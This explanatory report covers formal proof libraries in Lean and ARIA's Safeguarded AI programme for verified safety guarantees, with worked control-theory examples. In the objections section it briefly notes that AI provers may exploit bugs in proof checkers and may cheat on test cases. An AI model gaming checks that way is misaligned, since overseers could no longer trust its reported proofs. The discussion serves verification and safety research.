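Buzzard compares formal libraries to Bourbaki, the group of mathematicians who set out in the 1930s to rewrite their subject in the most general terms. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026), Bourbaki made mathematics more reliable, but its style suited concrete subjects such as graph theory badly, and prestigious departments sidelined those subjects for decades. The article reports a worry that Lean could have a similar effect, and considers graph theory a poor fit for it. However, in a 2025 reply to Montesi, Rida Hamadani described Mathlib's graph theory library as very active.

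Mathlib's definition of the derivative shows what generality does in practice. A school textbook defines the derivative of a function of one number as the limit of a ratio. Mathlib starts from a function f between two normed spaces, which are collections of vectors that have lengths. The derivative of f at a point x is the continuous linear map L for which

‖f(x + h) − f(x) − L(h)‖ / ‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0.

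L(h) is the best linear estimate of how much f changes when its input moves by h. For f(x) = x², the change is 2xh + h², so L(h) = 2xh. The textbook derivative, 2x, is L(1), which is how Mathlib defines the one-variable derivative. In *should scilib and mathlib be separate libraries?*, a discussion that Cha (2023) opened, Kudryashov explained that Mathlib has no separate definition of the derivative for real numbers.

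For a mathematician, the gain is that the chain rule needs only one proof. If f has derivative L at x, and g has derivative M at f(x), then the derivative of g(f(x)) at x is L followed by M. This holds for real and complex numbers, for functions on infinite-dimensional spaces, and for the p-adic numbers, which number theorists use and whose size depends on divisibility by a prime p.

Now suppose a control engineer is checking a heated tank with a metal jacket. The liquid is x degrees from its target and the jacket is y degrees from its own, and her certificate is B(x, y) = (x² + y²)/25. She needs its rate of change as the tank evolves, and her textbook tells her to multiply each partial derivative by the corresponding velocity and add the results:

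dB/dt = (2x · dx/dt + 2y · dy/dt) / 25.

In Mathlib the derivative of B at (x, y) is the linear map that sends (h, k) to (2xh + 2yk)/25. Applying it to the velocity (dx/dt, dy/dt) gives her formula in one step. This is neat once she understands it, but first she has to learn what a continuous linear map is. The definition doesn't include the partial derivatives a textbook would list, so she has to recover them by applying the map to (1, 0) and (0, 1).

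Other choices made for generality in the library can mislead her about what she has proved. Mathlib defines the length of a pair of real numbers as the larger of their absolute values, because that rule works for pairs of vectors from any normed spaces. Suppose she requires a robot to stay within 5 metres of its charger by writing ‖p‖ ≤ 5. The position (4, 4) satisfies this, although it is about 5.7 metres away. Mathlib has a separate type for pairs with straight-line distance, but she has to know to use it.

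Mathlib also sets the derivative to 0 wherever none exists. It does this for convenience rather than generality, because functions in Lean must return a value for every input and the convention lets users write down a derivative without first proving that it exists. Suppose a model of the first, simpler tank lets its deviation jump from 1 degree to 6 at noon and stay constant otherwise. Its derivative in Mathlib is then 0 at every moment, including noon, so the statement "the derivative of the deviation is never positive" is true even though the tank has passed its 5-degree limit. She could not use that statement to prove that the temperature never rose, since the relevant theorem also requires the function to be differentiable. But if she had made the statement itself her safety specification, Lean would have accepted it. An experienced user would avoid this problem by using Mathlib's separate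 notion for stating that the derivative exists and has a certain value.

Lean can prove that the derivative of x² at 3 is 6, but Mathlib's definition of the derivative contains no procedure for computing it. The Lean community makes almost no effort to keep definitions computable, because most current research does not need it and computable proofs are often longer and harder. Engineers do need numbers, and Buzzard added several years to his estimate for control theory if Schäg wanted them.

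Generality also requires more effort from contributors. Tyler Josephson, a chemical engineer who was planning a library for the sciences, wrote in Cha's thread that it would accept theorems about real numbers without extending them to other number systems. It would also keep one-dimensional mechanics alongside the three-dimensional version that includes it, so that scientists could read the library and add to it. Morrison called the claim that Mathlib only takes theorems in their most abstract form a straw man, and said it keeps a special case whenever the general version is harder to apply. But Morrison thought a special case is probably outside Mathlib's remit if its only merit is that people understand it more easily, and Josephson wanted theorems of that kind.

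Mathlib's abstract hierarchy also slows compilation. To add two real numbers, Lean has to search a hierarchy of structures such as groups, rings and ordered versions of each to find the addition operation. The search takes longer as the number of structures grows. Baanen and colleagues report that one reorganization of the ordered structures cut the time spent on such searches by 20% and sped up compilation of the whole library by 6%. Another change, to the way Mathlib treats functions that preserve structure, cut the computation needed to build it by 19%. This work benefits everyone who imports the library, but it requires continuing effort.

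Mathlib's generality does help the engineer when her problem grows. The state of the previous section's large tank is a whole temperature profile, which is a point in an infinite-dimensional space. A certificate for it might be the average squared deviation over the tank. Mathlib's definition covers this case, but a textbook definition for pairs of numbers does not. Weaker assumptions also help her, because she has fewer to prove. General definitions need fewer revisions too, which the Lean community gives as one reason for preferring them. Stable definitions would help with a safety case that engineers have to redo every time a power grid changes.

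Much of the work of understanding Mathlib's general definitions needs to be done only once. A control library could define "rate of change along a trajectory" using Mathlib's derivative, prove that it agrees with the textbook formula, and let engineers use only that. The objection to general definitions is therefore a much better argument for writing such a layer than for replacing Mathlib's definitions. Somebody still has to write the layer, and by Morrison's test much of it would not belong in Mathlib.

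### Credit, and the case of probability

Evidence about academic credit is mostly anecdotal. In his slides *What makes a mathematician tick?*, Buzzard writes that mathematicians are most excited by the announcement of a proof of a famous conjecture. Formal proofs of old theorems, he writes, give them "no interesting new insights", and most of his colleagues don't share his interest in them. Daws (2021) complains that researchers get very little credit for writing surveys or books, and that a new proof of a known result is almost something to apologize for. Formalizing a standard control theorem has two disadvantages, since the result is old and belongs to another field. Maintenance probably earns even less credit. Baanen and colleagues describe many contributors as volunteers or people who work on Mathlib as a side project, and most maintainers also have teaching, administrative or supervision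 duties.

Money can partly make up for the lack of credit. According to Quanta Magazine, Mathlib's maintainers have received more than $10 million, mostly from the financier Alex Gerko, and a handful of them work on it full time. A funder who wanted control theory in Mathlib could also pay people to add it, although they would still need reviewers who know the subject.

Probability theory is the best counterexample to this argument, because it is the applied subject that safety proofs need most and Mathlib has a lot of it. One of Buzzard's students, Kexing Ying, added the Radon–Nikodym theorem, which many textbooks use to construct conditional expectations. In Cha's thread, Shreyas Srinivas asked whether Mathlib would accept computer scientists' versions of concentration inequalities, which bound the chance that a random quantity strays far from its average. Rémy Degenne, who designs algorithms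 that learn from data as it arrives, replied that he used these inequalities all the time and didn't think of them as having separate versions, though he saw the point once Srinivas explained that he meant discrete probability. Contributors are also moving results from a separate Brownian motion project into Mathlib.

But probability meets every condition that the maintainers set. Mathematics departments teach it, Mathlib has people who can review it, and other fields reuse it. Its success in Mathlib is good evidence that the general theory behind the tank proof will keep growing, but weaker evidence that the theory of controlled systems built on it will. The short theorem about barrier certificates that Mathlib still lacks might well get in as a small addition to the theory of martingales. A full theory of feedback systems, with its own definitions of controllers, disturbances and safe sets,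 would count as a new subject. Contributors would have to persuade the maintainers that it belongs in Mathlib and then find someone there who could review it.

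## The case for a purpose-built modelling language: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has run since mid-2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to create a common language for world models, safety specifications and certificates, and a platform to store them and check the proofs. A funder that wanted safety proofs about power grids could instead pay people to write and review control theory for Mathlib. Experts who are not mathematicians, such as grid engineers and epidemiologists, would use ARIA's language to model their own fields with help from AI systems.

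A library adds definitions and theorems to an existing language, as Mathlib does for Lean. ARIA's plan covers the language itself, with a grammar and an exact meaning for everything one can write in it, as well as a database, version control, several proof checkers and a user interface. Users would contribute most of the libraries later.

ARIA makes its case without criticizing Mathlib. In its April 2024 call for theory proposals, ARIA asked applicants to define their problems by criteria that one could in principle encode in Lean 4. It complained there that modellers have split into groups that don't know each other's abstractions. An expert on supply chains and an expert on electrical transients may each have good models but no way to combine them.

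### What the language has to express

The theory call offered up to £3.5m for the first year and listed the kinds of system the language should describe. Most already have their own notation, software and specialists. The table's right-hand column gives examples of what each family could describe on a power grid.

| Family | Some members on ARIA's list | Possible use on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | ordinary, partial, stochastic, jump-diffusion | frequency that drifts with demand and jumps when a power station fails |
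| Markov processes | Markov chains, decision processes, stochastic games, mean-field games | a controller's choices, or thousands of home batteries reacting to one price |
| Hybrid systems | generalized stochastic hybrid systems | a generator that behaves differently once it disconnects |
| Petri nets | stochastic and coloured variants | repair crews and spare parts moving between jobs |
| Probabilistic models | Bayesian networks, causal models, probabilistic programs | how weather, wind output and demand depend on each other |

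ARIA classes large language models as probabilistic programs because they generate text by repeatedly drawing the next word from a distribution that depends on the words so far. A world model could then describe an AI agent and the machinery the agent controls in the same language.

ARIA also wants to avoid assuming that a system has finitely many states, or that finitely many numbers describe each state. Its one remaining condition is that the state space be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact sets cover it. A set is compact, roughly, if finitely many sample points can approximate all of it to any given accuracy. The real line is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on are compact and cover it. The temperature profiles of a large tank can vary in infinitely many independent ways, so they fail the condition under the usual distance between functions, but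 they meet it under a weaker notion of closeness that ignores very fine variations. Anyone modelling heat flow in the language would have to choose such a notion.

World models should also combine uncertainty with probabilities (stochasticity) and uncertainty without them (nondeterminism), as Dalrymple and colleagues' sets of distributions do. ARIA argues that probability is not enough because some sets of possibilities have no natural probability measure. As a baseline, it suggests credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that contain every mixture of their members. ARIA adds partiality, which means a model may give no answer, for instance if a computation inside it never finishes.

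Probability and nondeterminism are awkward to combine because the order of events matters. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two power lines will fail, and an operator reinforces one of them. The modeller assumes nothing about how she chooses. She picks the right line with probability one half if she chooses before the coin lands, but the probability could be anything from 0 to 1 if she chooses after seeing it. Participants in a December 2023 ARIA workshop called this dependence on order very inconvenient for probabilistic programming and asked whether naming the random variables explicitly could remove it.

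Models of different kinds must also fit together, and ARIA lists three ways to join them. A system can switch between modes, like a heater that sometimes gets stuck on. Two systems can run side by side and share a boundary where their values must match, such as the power flowing between neighbouring grids. Or one system's behaviour can set another's parameters. ARIA's first thesis gives the example of a lockdown that changes demand on a power grid. An epidemiologist might model the lockdown as a Markov process while an engineer models the grid with differential equations.

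The language should also let engineers state that one model simplifies another. An engineer could then prove something about a model that gives a tank a single temperature and apply the result to a model with the tank's full temperature profile, as long as she shows that the simple model allows every behaviour of the detailed one.

Specifications can be more subtle than a limit on temperature. ARIA gives the example of a bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Harm from a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway doesn't count towards this probability. To state this bound, the language has to be able to express a comparison between two runs of the same model with the same storm, one with the controller's actions and one without.

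The certificates on ARIA's list come from separate research traditions:

- Automated solvers for logical formulas can record their reasoning in formats such as Alethe and LFSC.
- A branch-and-bound tree splits a range of inputs into pieces and gives a bound for each, which would suit the neural-network inequality from the tank example.
- Positivity certificates rewrite a polynomial so that its sign is obvious, as when x² − 2x + 2 becomes (x − 1)² + 1.
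- Reach-avoid supermartingales extend the supermartingale argument for the tank to show that a system probably reaches a goal without entering a bad region.

ARIA asked for a language that could check at least two kinds of certificate and be extended to others later. The language also had to handle a neural network with 10⁸ parameters (large for a controller but small for a language model) without treating it as a black box.

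Version control may matter most to people who run real systems. ARIA wanted a small change to one component to require only small changes to the system model and its certificates. A grid operator who connects a new battery would then update part of the safety proof instead of redoing it all.

### The meta-ontology argument

In ARIA's usage, an ontology is a list of the kinds of things in the world and the ways they can relate, such as generators, substations, and lines that connect one substation to another. A meta-ontology is a framework for writing many such lists. ARIA gives the example of ordinary differential equations, which people use to describe both generators and viruses, although neither is part of the theory.

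ARIA argues for building only a meta-ontology, a common foundation in which people can express and combine specialized languages. Physical safety is a property of the world, so a developer needs a model of the world to guarantee that nobody gets hurt. She doesn't need one to require that a controller's output change little when its input changes slightly. Because every guarantee of physical safety rests on the model, people have to be able to read and audit it. But the language's designers can't list the world's contents in advance. ARIA quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the world's complexity is endless and that researchers should build in only general methods for capturing it. Choosing one existing framework would avoid a fixed list, but ARIA warns in its May 2026 thesis that it would still limit the applications too early.

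Lean already meets much of this description. A skilled user could define every system in the table in Lean, and Mathlib's Markov kernels and general derivatives would give her a start on many of them. She would still lack a standard way to connect them. A Markov chain and a differential equation are unrelated objects in Lean, so to join them she would have to define what joining means and prove theorems about it. Twenty kinds of system make 190 pairs, and a framework that covered them all would be very useful, but someone could write it in Lean. The meta-ontology argument therefore strongly supports a general theory of connected systems, but gives less reason to create a new language for it.

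ARIA is betting that the general theory can come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them and the ways those maps combine. ARIA reasons that Petri nets, electronic circuits, hybrid automata and the syntax trees of programs are all diagrams, meaning objects related under specific rules, so one theory of diagrams could cover them all.

### A preheater and a tank

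Suppose a preheater warms the liquid that flows into the heated tank. Its output is h degrees away from its target, and each minute the water supply disturbs it by v:

h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + v(t).

The tank's own deviation X then follows

X(t+1) = 0.9 X(t) + h(t).

Two engineers certify the two parts separately. The preheater's engineer assumes that v never exceeds 0.25 degrees in either direction. If h is within 0.5 degrees now, it will be within 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 degrees next minute, so she can guarantee that it stays within that range. The tank's engineer assumes that the incoming liquid is within 0.5 degrees of its target. A deviation below 5 degrees then stays below 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5 degrees.

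Connecting the parts takes three checks. The engineers' assumptions about the water supply must cover what the preheater needs, the preheater's guarantee must imply the tank's assumption, and the two guarantees together must imply the claim about the whole system. All three hold here, so the tank stays safe as long as the supply meets the assumptions. If a manager buys a cheaper preheater that guarantees only 0.8 degrees, the second check fails, and neither engineer has to reopen her proof to find out why. A preheater that guarantees 0.4 degrees passes that check immediately.

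This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists have long used to verify programs. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which ARIA funded, puts it in categorical form. The paper describes a component by two functions. One gives the component's output for each state, and the other takes a state and an input and gives a change of state. The definition leaves open what a change of state is. If it is a next state, the component is deterministic, like the preheater. It can also be a set of possible next states, a probability distribution over them, or a rate of change, which gives a differential equation. So one definition covers several families in ARIA's list.

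They describe the wiring between components by a similar pair of functions, called a lens in category theory, which passes outputs forward and inputs back. Connecting components then amounts to composing lenses, and a lens counts as certified when it passes the three checks above. A second rule, for simplification, lets a detailed model inherit a simple model's certificate if the detailed model maps correctly onto the simple one.

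The method also works in feedback loops, where a controller and the system it controls each rely on the other. This avoids circular reasoning because a component's output depends only on its present state. The guarantees for one minute therefore ensure that the assumptions hold for that minute, so both components stay safe in the next.

Continuous time needs a further idea. Let x be the preheater's deviation, y the tank's and a the disturbance, and choose units of time and temperature so that

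dx/dt = −x + a and dy/dt = −y + x.

Because 2ax is at most x² + a², the rate of change of x² is at most a² − x². For the same reason, the rate of change of y² is at most x² − y². An engineer who simply adds the two certificates gets a bound of a² − y² on the growth of x² + y². The term in x has cancelled, so the sum no longer proves that the preheater's deviation shrinks. If she uses V = 2x² + y² instead, she gets

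dV/dt ≤ 2a² − x² − y² ≤ 2a² − V/2.

V therefore settles to at most four times the square of the largest disturbance, and the tank's deviation to at most twice that disturbance. Each certificate has some decay to spare, and connecting the components uses part of it. Capucci and Myers call this spare decay "slack" and include it in their rules so that a user can check whether enough remains after each connection.

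The paper goes a long way toward answering the 2023 workshop's question of whether safety proofs for components could combine into a proof for the whole. However, the version for differential equations, which control engineers would use most, did not fit the general method and needed a separate construction. Random components that run side by side have independent randomness, so a modeller who wants one storm to threaten two power lines has to make the storm a component that feeds both. The paper also leaves models with probabilities and hidden states, supermartingale certificates and practical software to future work.

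### A platform for AI agents

In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2m for three to six teams to build the language's software platform and its interfaces. The platform had to accept several proof formats, including neural barrier certificates, branch-and-bound certificates and logs from logical solvers. It also had to work with a Lean 4 language server, the program that an editor or AI system uses to have Lean check a file and report errors.

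By May 2026 ARIA had become more ambitious. It argued that today's proof infrastructure was designed for human users and would not suit many AI agents working in parallel on proofs perhaps several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Lean fits this description, though ARIA doesn't single it out. People write Lean proofs as text files, and the usual tools for merging two people's work compare it line by line.

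If one agent adds a battery to a grid model while another tightens an assumption about demand, their edits may touch different lines, so a text merge succeeds. But the combined model may break a proof that relied on the old demand figure. ARIA wants the platform to store models and proofs as structured objects, so that a merge can identify the constraint that the combination violates. The database should also be able to refuse an entry that lacks a required proof, and adding a fact should not force the system to recheck everything else. Each agent would work on its own copy and share changes later, with a proof checker close enough to the AI model to return results quickly. The platform would also store certificates next to the models they certify and keep counterexamples from failed attempts for the next search.

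The case for such a platform is plausible, but Lean has handled more than one might expect. Anthropic's AI agents used it for their whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A grid model, unlike that proof, has to change over time, which is why ARIA wants merging and incremental checking. Those features do not obviously require a new modelling language, since a team could in principle store Lean proofs in a way that supports them.

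### What has changed since 2024

The original programme included a machine learning strand, in which ARIA planned to give £18m to a single non-profit organization to develop AI systems that could build world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could approve. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no winner. ARIA moved the £18m to the language and platform, a sum larger than the whole budget of the earlier call for the platform and interfaces.

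ARIA also changed its first application. In 2024 it planned to show that AI could manage something physical, such as a power grid or a supply chain, under a quantitative guarantee. It hoped this would persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind verified safeguards. By May 2026 ARIA thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA reasons that defenders must secure every entry point because attackers need only one sufficient chain of weaknesses, and that AI is making weaknesses easier to find. As a precedent, the formally verified operating-system kernel seL4 held up when experts attacked real systems that used it, including a manned helicopter, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

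ARIA has since dropped a planned second call for physical applications and committed £22m to eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, now directs it.

The change makes sense on ARIA's own terms, but it weakens the programme as a test of the ideas in this section. A proof that a firewall blocks every forbidden packet concerns a discrete program and doesn't need Brownian motion, control theory or a model of the weather. The cybersecurity teams don't have to use the new language either. In SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA invites them to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". ARIA intends to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late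 2027, which leaves about a year. The eight projects could therefore all succeed without showing whether anyone can certify a power grid in the new language.

### What the programme has built

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards through its theory call, but its list of theory projects has 22, of which it marks 15 as active and 7 as closed. They include work on supermartingale certificates, Petri nets, categorical probability and logics for verifying neural networks. The teams were meant to produce a single reference definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. In May 2026, ARIA still described this as a goal.

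CatColab, a modelling program from the Topos Institute that ARIA includes in the programme's reading list, gives the best idea of what using the language might be like. According to MCP Market, a directory of tools for AI systems, several people can use it to build, validate and simulate a model together. They can draw stock-and-flow diagrams, which epidemiologists use to track how many people are infected and how fast they recover, and turn diagrams into differential equations. This kind of validation can show that a diagram is well formed, and a simulation shows what happens from one starting point, but neither gives an upper bound on the probability of harm.

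HASH, a start-up, leads the project on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses. The original plan called for this kind of domain modelling, and the interviews help establish how drugs get to hospitals, which mathematics alone cannot do. ARIA reports the models and the industrial partners, but no machine-checked guarantee about the models.

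Capucci and Myers prove their composition rules on paper. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025), which cites ARIA's thesis, deals with uncertainty without probabilities in a related framework. ARIA's project list includes no Lean library among the teams' outputs. Today, Lean and Mathlib would be a better choice for checking the heated tank's 0.08 bound by computer.

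### Objections and replies

Trust in a new proof checker has to be built up over time. Even Lean's small kernel, after years of use, recently needed a fix for a serious flaw. ARIA's platform would need checkers for at least half a dozen formats, running in parallel and perhaps on graphics processors. Each checker could have bugs, and AI systems searching hard for proofs are good at finding them.

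ARIA's 2024 thesis tries to keep the checkers simple. It defines a certificate as something that can be checked by an algorithm simple enough to understand and formally verify by hand, and says that ARIA's proof checker should itself be formally verified. If a team verified each checker in Lean, users would need to trust little beyond Lean's kernel and the connections between formats. A log from a logical solver proves a formula, and somebody has to show that the formula means the same as the engineer's model. A safety case that used three formats would need three such proofs. ARIA recognizes a related problem for regulators, who need good reason to believe that a proof they did not produce is about the system in front of them. Regulators can already hire people who know Lean, but it will be years before they can hire people who know a new language.

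Today's AI provers also depend on the library they learned. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, both on ARIA's reading list, write proofs in Lean using Mathlib. Part of this dependence comes from training, since a model that has seen many proofs about Mathlib's conditional expectation has learned which theorems exist, what hypotheses they require and how to apply them. The other part is logical and would affect even a perfect prover. If ARIA's language had its own definition of conditional expectation, Mathlib's theorems would not apply to it until someone proved that the two definitions agree.

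Each concept needs only one proof that the definitions agree. As for habits, Dalrymple argued in 2025 that AI companies are eager for new and difficult training tasks, so ARIA could release its tools as open source and let the companies train their models on them. He added that a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case. This is a reasonable expectation, and provers already face a mild version of the problem whenever Mathlib renames its theorems. But companies will train on the new language only if they think it worthwhile, and Mathlib will keep growing in the meantime. Nobody knows how large the handicap is, and ARIA gives no measurement. One could measure it by asking the same model to prove the tank's bound in both languages.

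A new language also begins without theorems, while Mathlib has hundreds of thousands. This matters less for a user who checks certificates, because that user needs few theorems. Somebody can prove once for everyone that barrier certificates work, so the tank's engineer has to supply only a function and some algebra. That proof belongs to the theory of the system type. The best argument for the programme is that ARIA has been paying people to develop this theory, which nobody is an obvious candidate to develop. But each kind of certificate needs such a proof for each kind of system it covers, and those proofs use the general theory that Mathlib has and the new language lacks. ARIA could avoid rebuilding that theory by defining the language's meaning inside Lean, so that every model in it is also a Mathlib object. Its documents allow for this without committing to it.

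Nobody has settled who will look after the language when the programme ends. ARIA lists maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors among its open questions. It requires teams to release software under terms that let anyone reuse and extend it, which helps but doesn't supply people to maintain it. Mathlib has maintainers and donors and still struggles to review contributions. It also had a committed community before it had much money, whereas ARIA's language would need to find one quickly after its main funding stopped.

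ARIA hopes for something like the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which led to SQL, still the language of most databases. SQL lasted because companies built products on it and employed people to keep those products working. The cybersecurity projects may create similar demand for verified software, but they give grid operators and drug companies little reason to adopt a language for modelling the physical world. If nobody has adopted it by the end of 2027, HASH and the few others who have built such models may have to maintain the tools themselves or move their work to Lean.

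## Domain libraries in practice: computer science, physics, applied modelling and control

Researchers whose field Mathlib can't accommodate can still build a library in Lean, with their own definitions and reviewers, and import general mathematics from Mathlib. Computer scientists, physicists and a researcher who models markets and queues have each built such a library since 2024. Engineers who verify cars and aircraft were already using KeYmaera X, a proof assistant that has its own logic and does not use Mathlib.

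### Computer science: CSLib

CSLib, the computer science library, contains Montesi's transition systems, which Mathlib's maintainers had turned down. A steering committee with members from Amazon, Google DeepMind, the Lean FRO and three universities raises money for CSLib and sets its direction. Montesi leads the maintainers, who decide what the library includes. Clark Barrett of Stanford and Amazon, a committee member, announced the launch in *Official Announcement* (2026).

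Montesi and his co-authors divide CSLib into two pillars. The first is a collection of computer science theory in Lean, including models of computation, algorithms and data structures. The second is a set of tools for proving ordinary programs correct, centred on Boole, a small programming language embedded in Lean. A translator would turn Rust or Python code into Boole, and CSLib would then generate the statements to be proved in Lean.

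One example is a Boole program that adds up the numbers from 0 to n − 1. The specification requires the answer to be n(n − 1)/2. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass of the loop. Here the invariant is that the counter i is at most n and the sum so far is i(i − 1)/2. Lean then requires proofs that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it gives the right answer when i reaches n. The programmer must also require n to be non-negative, because for n = −3 the loop would never run and the program would return 0, while the formula gives 6. An automated solver finds the proofs, and a tool called Lean-SMT rebuilds them for Lean's kernel, so users have to trust the translation from Rust or Python but not the solver.

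Boole is at an early stage. In January 2026, a user in *Fabrizio Montesi*, a discussion that Himmel (2026) opened, could find only a placeholder file for it in CSLib's repository. Barrett, who serves on the committee with Montesi, gave a demonstration in May and listed larger programs and realistic programming languages as next steps. The plan is to verify one substantial real-world system by the end of 2027.

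*Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026) describes CSLib's formalizations of program equivalence, a standard calculus for concurrent processes, and typed programming languages. Henson and Montesi design definitions so that Lean's automated tactic `grind` can do the routine steps, and they treat its failures as a sign that a definition needs work. In CSLib, it takes one line to prove the textbook theorem that a machine with several possible next states recognizes the same strings as a deterministic machine built from it.

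CSLib's maintainers also want definitions that run, and Mathlib's often don't. In Mathlib, a type is infinite if its members can't be matched one-to-one with those of any finite set. This definition gives no method for finding a new member, which a computer scientist needs when choosing an unused variable name. CSLib therefore has a second definition with a function that takes any finite set of names and returns a name outside it. The maintainers connect the two definitions so that theorems about one can be used with the other.

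A separate library also lets people experiment. In the thread that Chou started, Chris Henson doubted that he would have pushed automation as far inside Mathlib. Violeta Hernández described how combinatorial game theory was moved out of Mathlib when its contributors wanted a redesign that would have changed about 3,000 lines. They "moved fast and broke stuff" in their own repository, and she considers the result a success.

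The disadvantage of keeping the libraries separate is that Mathlib and CSLib now both define finite automata, simple machines that read strings. CSLib's version builds on its transition systems, which Mathlib lacks. In *Move automata theory in mathlib to CSLib?*, Montesi (2025) proposed moving Mathlib's version into CSLib, and most people who expressed a view supported him. But Buzzard wanted Mathlib to keep the basic definitions, because mathematicians use automata to study certain groups. Mario Carneiro thought CSLib's maintainers should join Mathlib and maintain this area there. Morrison replied that Mathlib adds maintainers slowly, partly because each one takes part in decisions about the whole library. Mac Malone suggested that Lean's tools could eventually let the two libraries import parts of each other.

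Barrett describes code reasoning as "base camp" for the AI safety Everest. The comparison is fair for software, because a proof that a program respects its limits holds no matter who wrote it. CSLib's transition systems are less useful for a power grid, because they don't include probabilities. Montesi expects CSLib to cover probabilistic automata later.

CSLib's white paper commits to human review of every definition and proof, with AI tools only advising. One of its examples shows why definitions need human review. To count the comparisons a sorting algorithm makes, a programmer marks each one in the code. Lean can then prove that sorting n items takes at most about n log₂ n comparisons. If the programmer forgets a mark, Lean's kernel still accepts the proof, but the theorem undercounts the comparisons.

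### Physics: Physlib

Physlib began as *HepLean* (2024), Joseph Tooby-Smith's library for high-energy physics. It later became PhysLean, and in March 2026 it merged with a library for quantum information, according to Physlib's *Quantum Information in Lean*. Seven volunteer maintainers run it under the same community organization as Mathlib.

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *PhysLean moving again*, says the merger was meant to stop physicists from scattering their work. Alex Meiburg, who ran the quantum library, explained that several small physics projects had duplicated each other's work or used incompatible definitions, and that some had no interest in contributing to a shared library. Meiburg thinks Mathlib succeeded because its contributors integrated everything tightly. One participant asked whether two smaller libraries would be more modular, as in scientific Python. Even the names overlap,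 since *Lean4Physics* (2025) introduced an unrelated library called PhysLib, with its own system of physical units. So far the merger is mostly organizational, since the two halves of Physlib remain essentially separate.

Physlib's maintainers organize it by area of physics, require a physical explanation for every definition, and accept only mainstream physics. It covers topics from electromagnetism to string theory. Contributors may start from whichever equations suit their problem, without first deriving them from something more fundamental. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, advise stating physical laws as assumptions of a theorem instead of adding them to Lean as axioms. If the assumptions of a theorem about a heated tank contradict each other, the theorem applies to no tank, but if they are added as axioms, anyone who imports the file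 can prove any statement.

Physlib's maintainers review its core library closely. A second part, PhyslibAlpha, accepts large or AI-written contributions after automated checks and one quick review, and its maintainers don't promise to repair them.

Krippendorf and colleagues write that many physics projects accept a new definition only with theorems that constrain its meaning, such as theorems about special cases, symmetries and limits. A safety engineer who defines the probability that a tank fails could likewise prove that it is 0 when no temperature is unsafe and 1 when the tank starts at an unsafe temperature. Neither proof would be difficult, and a badly wrong definition would probably fail to satisfy one of the theorems.

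Formalization has already corrected some physics. Krippendorf and colleagues report that a stability condition in a widely cited 2006 paper on a theory with two Higgs fields missed some edge cases. In quantum information, Meiburg and two colleagues formalized the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. Other researchers had found a gap in its original proof, and the formalization checked the corrected proof and exposed a few smaller errors. These results concern theories, not the safety of a machine.

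### Applied modelling: a library written by AI agents

Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech, who studies markets, ratings and elections, created Applied Modeling Lib so that researchers could formalize their own papers without learning Lean. He reports that he has not written a line of Lean. An AI agent reads a paper, writes its definitions and theorems in Lean, and proves the theorems. It moves results that other papers seem likely to need into a shared library.

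The project has grown quickly. When Garg (2026) described it in *EconCSLib*, which uses the library's earlier name, it held 20 complete papers and 4 partial ones in just under a million lines. By late 2026 it had 38 complete papers, 3 partial ones and 2,368,560 lines, about as many as Mathlib. Roughly a quarter of those lines are shared code, and the rest are specific to individual papers.

| Shared layer | Examples of its contents | Lines |
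|---|---|---|
| Probability | martingales, Markov chains, Poisson processes | 197,122 |
| Queueing | waiting times, priority service, many-server queues | 151,201 |
| Learning and statistics | calibration, bandits, reinforcement learning | 61,555 |
| General mathematics | fixed-point theorems, convexity, graphs | 54,675 |
| Optimization | duality, gradient descent, stochastic optimization | 20,569 |
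| Six areas closer to applications | auctions, matching, voting, fairness | 116,017 |

The queueing layer is the closest match here to the heated tank. A queue has a state (the number of people waiting), random disturbances (new arrivals) and a controller (whoever sets the price or opens another counter). Formalising a 1969 paper on using tolls to shorten queues takes only 922 lines of code specific to that paper. However, queueing theory often deals with long-run behaviour, such as typical waiting times, while a safety proof is about the chance of ever reaching a bad state.

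Garg puts each paper's main definitions and theorems in one short file, which makes it easier to check that the agent translated the theorems correctly. A language model that has not seen the paper translates the Lean statements back into ordinary mathematics, and another compares the result with the original wording. A separate audit covers how the statements fit together, because early attempts contained errors that nobody could find by checking each statement alone. Automated checks stop a paper from counting as complete until it has passed this process.

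The same AI system writes the statements and judges them, and Garg acknowledges that it could make the same mistake twice. People can compare the versions themselves on a dashboard, but by July 2026 they had reviewed only 10 of the 865 statements that Garg lists. All 10 came from one paper, and the reviewers marked two of them as uncertain. Garg also says he can't easily tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a common method for choosing between options, is right. The most frequent errors include theorems that assume part of what they should prove.

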